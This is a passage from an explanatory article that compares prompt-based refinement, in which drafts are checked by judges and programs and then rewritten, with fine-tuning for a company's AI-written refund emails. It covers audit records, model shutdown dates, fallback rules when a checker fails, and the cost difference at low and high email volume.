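Refinement also suits rules that apply to a single user. With LoRA, the extra weights for each user take up little space, but somebody still has to collect that user's examples, train the weights and test them. Ueda and Takayanagi argue that the cost of training, the lack of data and the privacy risks are often bigger obstacles than the extra tokens used by refinement. Deleting a preference from a list is also simpler than removing its influence from a model.

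#### Keeping a record

For each email, a refinement system can save the version of the list, the draft, each verdict with its evidence, and the final text. If a customer complains that an email gave the wrong date, the company can see whether the error came from the model's draft or the rewriter.

The record can show that a judge approved the email's tone, but not that the judge was right. It also contains customers' details, so the company should decide who can read it and when to delete it. A company with a fine-tuned model could keep a similar record without delaying the user by running the checkers after sending each answer.

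#### Surviving a model upgrade

A closed model may be shut down before the benefits of repeated training justify its cost. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and will shut it down on 11 December 2026, 16 months later. The company promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, unless safety or legal concerns require it to act sooner.

The replacement model also may not support fine-tuning yet. In the forum post *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a developer said they ran a service on fine-tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google planned to shut down Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2026, but the developer could not yet fine-tune any Gemini 3 model to replace it. Google added Gemini 3.5 Flash to its sample code after the post was written.

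A company can keep its list of constraints when it switches models, but it has to retest its prompts and judges. OpenAI's o3, which had the highest score on the hard judging cases in *RubricEval*, shuts down on the same day as GPT-5. A company that used o3 as a judge would have to find a replacement and measure how often it raises false alarms.

Providers can also withdraw their tools. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its stored prompts and advised developers to move the prompts into their own code. The developer's code is also a good place to keep the constraint list and the checking programs.

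A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model can keep its own copy, so a provider can't force it to stop using the model. The company would still have to fine-tune again to move to a better model.

#### When the checker is down

A refinement system needs a rule for what to do when a checker doesn't return a result in time. It can send the draft unchecked, which keeps the service running, or hold it, which protects the user from a serious fault. The rule can be based on the priorities in the structured list. If the tone judge is down but the refund email passes the three programs' checks, the system could send it, because the tone is only "preferred". If the program that looks for the date doesn't return a result, the system should show the draft to the support worker with a warning.

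Adding a judge and a rewriter also makes failures more likely. If they and the writer each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three are available about 99.7% of the time. Without a fallback, a request that needs all three would fail about three times as often as one that needs only the writer.

### What fine-tuning does better

A fine-tuned model that complies reliably needs no second call to check or rewrite its answer. It can start answering at once, which matters for products such as voice assistants, where even a pause of a few seconds is awkward. The company also has no judge to monitor and no rewriter that might damage a good draft.

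Training can also replace long instructions. If the company put a 2,000-token style guide in every prompt, the guide would cost $4,000 over a million requests to GPT-6.2 Sol. A model trained to follow the style would not need the guide. Caching could reduce the $4,000 to about $200 plus storage, so this advantage is largest when requests are too infrequent for the provider to keep the guide cached.

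Some styles are hard to describe even in a long prompt. *Mastering Model Adaptation* (Brown, 2026), a Google Cloud guide, lists consistent brand style and unusual output formats as reasons to consider fine-tuning. Google sells fine-tuning, but the reasoning is sound for a company with hundreds of good examples and a style that rarely changes.

Fine-tuning can save far more if it lets a small model replace a large one. On each request, the company then saves the difference between the two models' prices, plus the cost of the checks and rewrites. But it may have to pay for the small model even when nobody uses it. One chip rented around the clock at $2 an hour costs about $1,460 a month.

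### The refund emails at low and high volume

Suppose fine-tuning lowers the share of flagged emails from 25% to 5%, and the company keeps the same checks. If the trained model has the same token prices as the original, each email costs about $0.0005 less. The table compares a small support team with a large company.

| | 1,000 emails a month | 2 million emails a month |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts from GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.40 | $4,800 |
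| Extra cost of refinement | $0.73 | $1,450 |
| Monthly saving from fine-tuning | $0.53 | $1,064 |
| Time to recover $2,000 | More than 300 years | About eight weeks |

Refinement costs the small team less than a dollar a month, so the team has no financial reason to fine-tune. The worker can also change the comma rule from one email to the next.

The large company would save about $12,800 a year, enough to pay for six training runs at $2,000 each. Fine-tuning is therefore worthwhile if the company's rules change twice a year, but if they change every month, the company would have to leave the changing rules in the prompt or the list and train only on the stable ones.

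The large company should test a cheaper model before it trains anything. If GPT-6 Luna wrote, checked and rewrote the emails, and half of its drafts needed a rewrite, it would cost about $550 a month, compared with $6,250 for GPT-6.2 Sol with refinement. People would have to compare the two sets of emails, because sending worse answers to two million customers could easily cost the company more than the $5,700 it saves.
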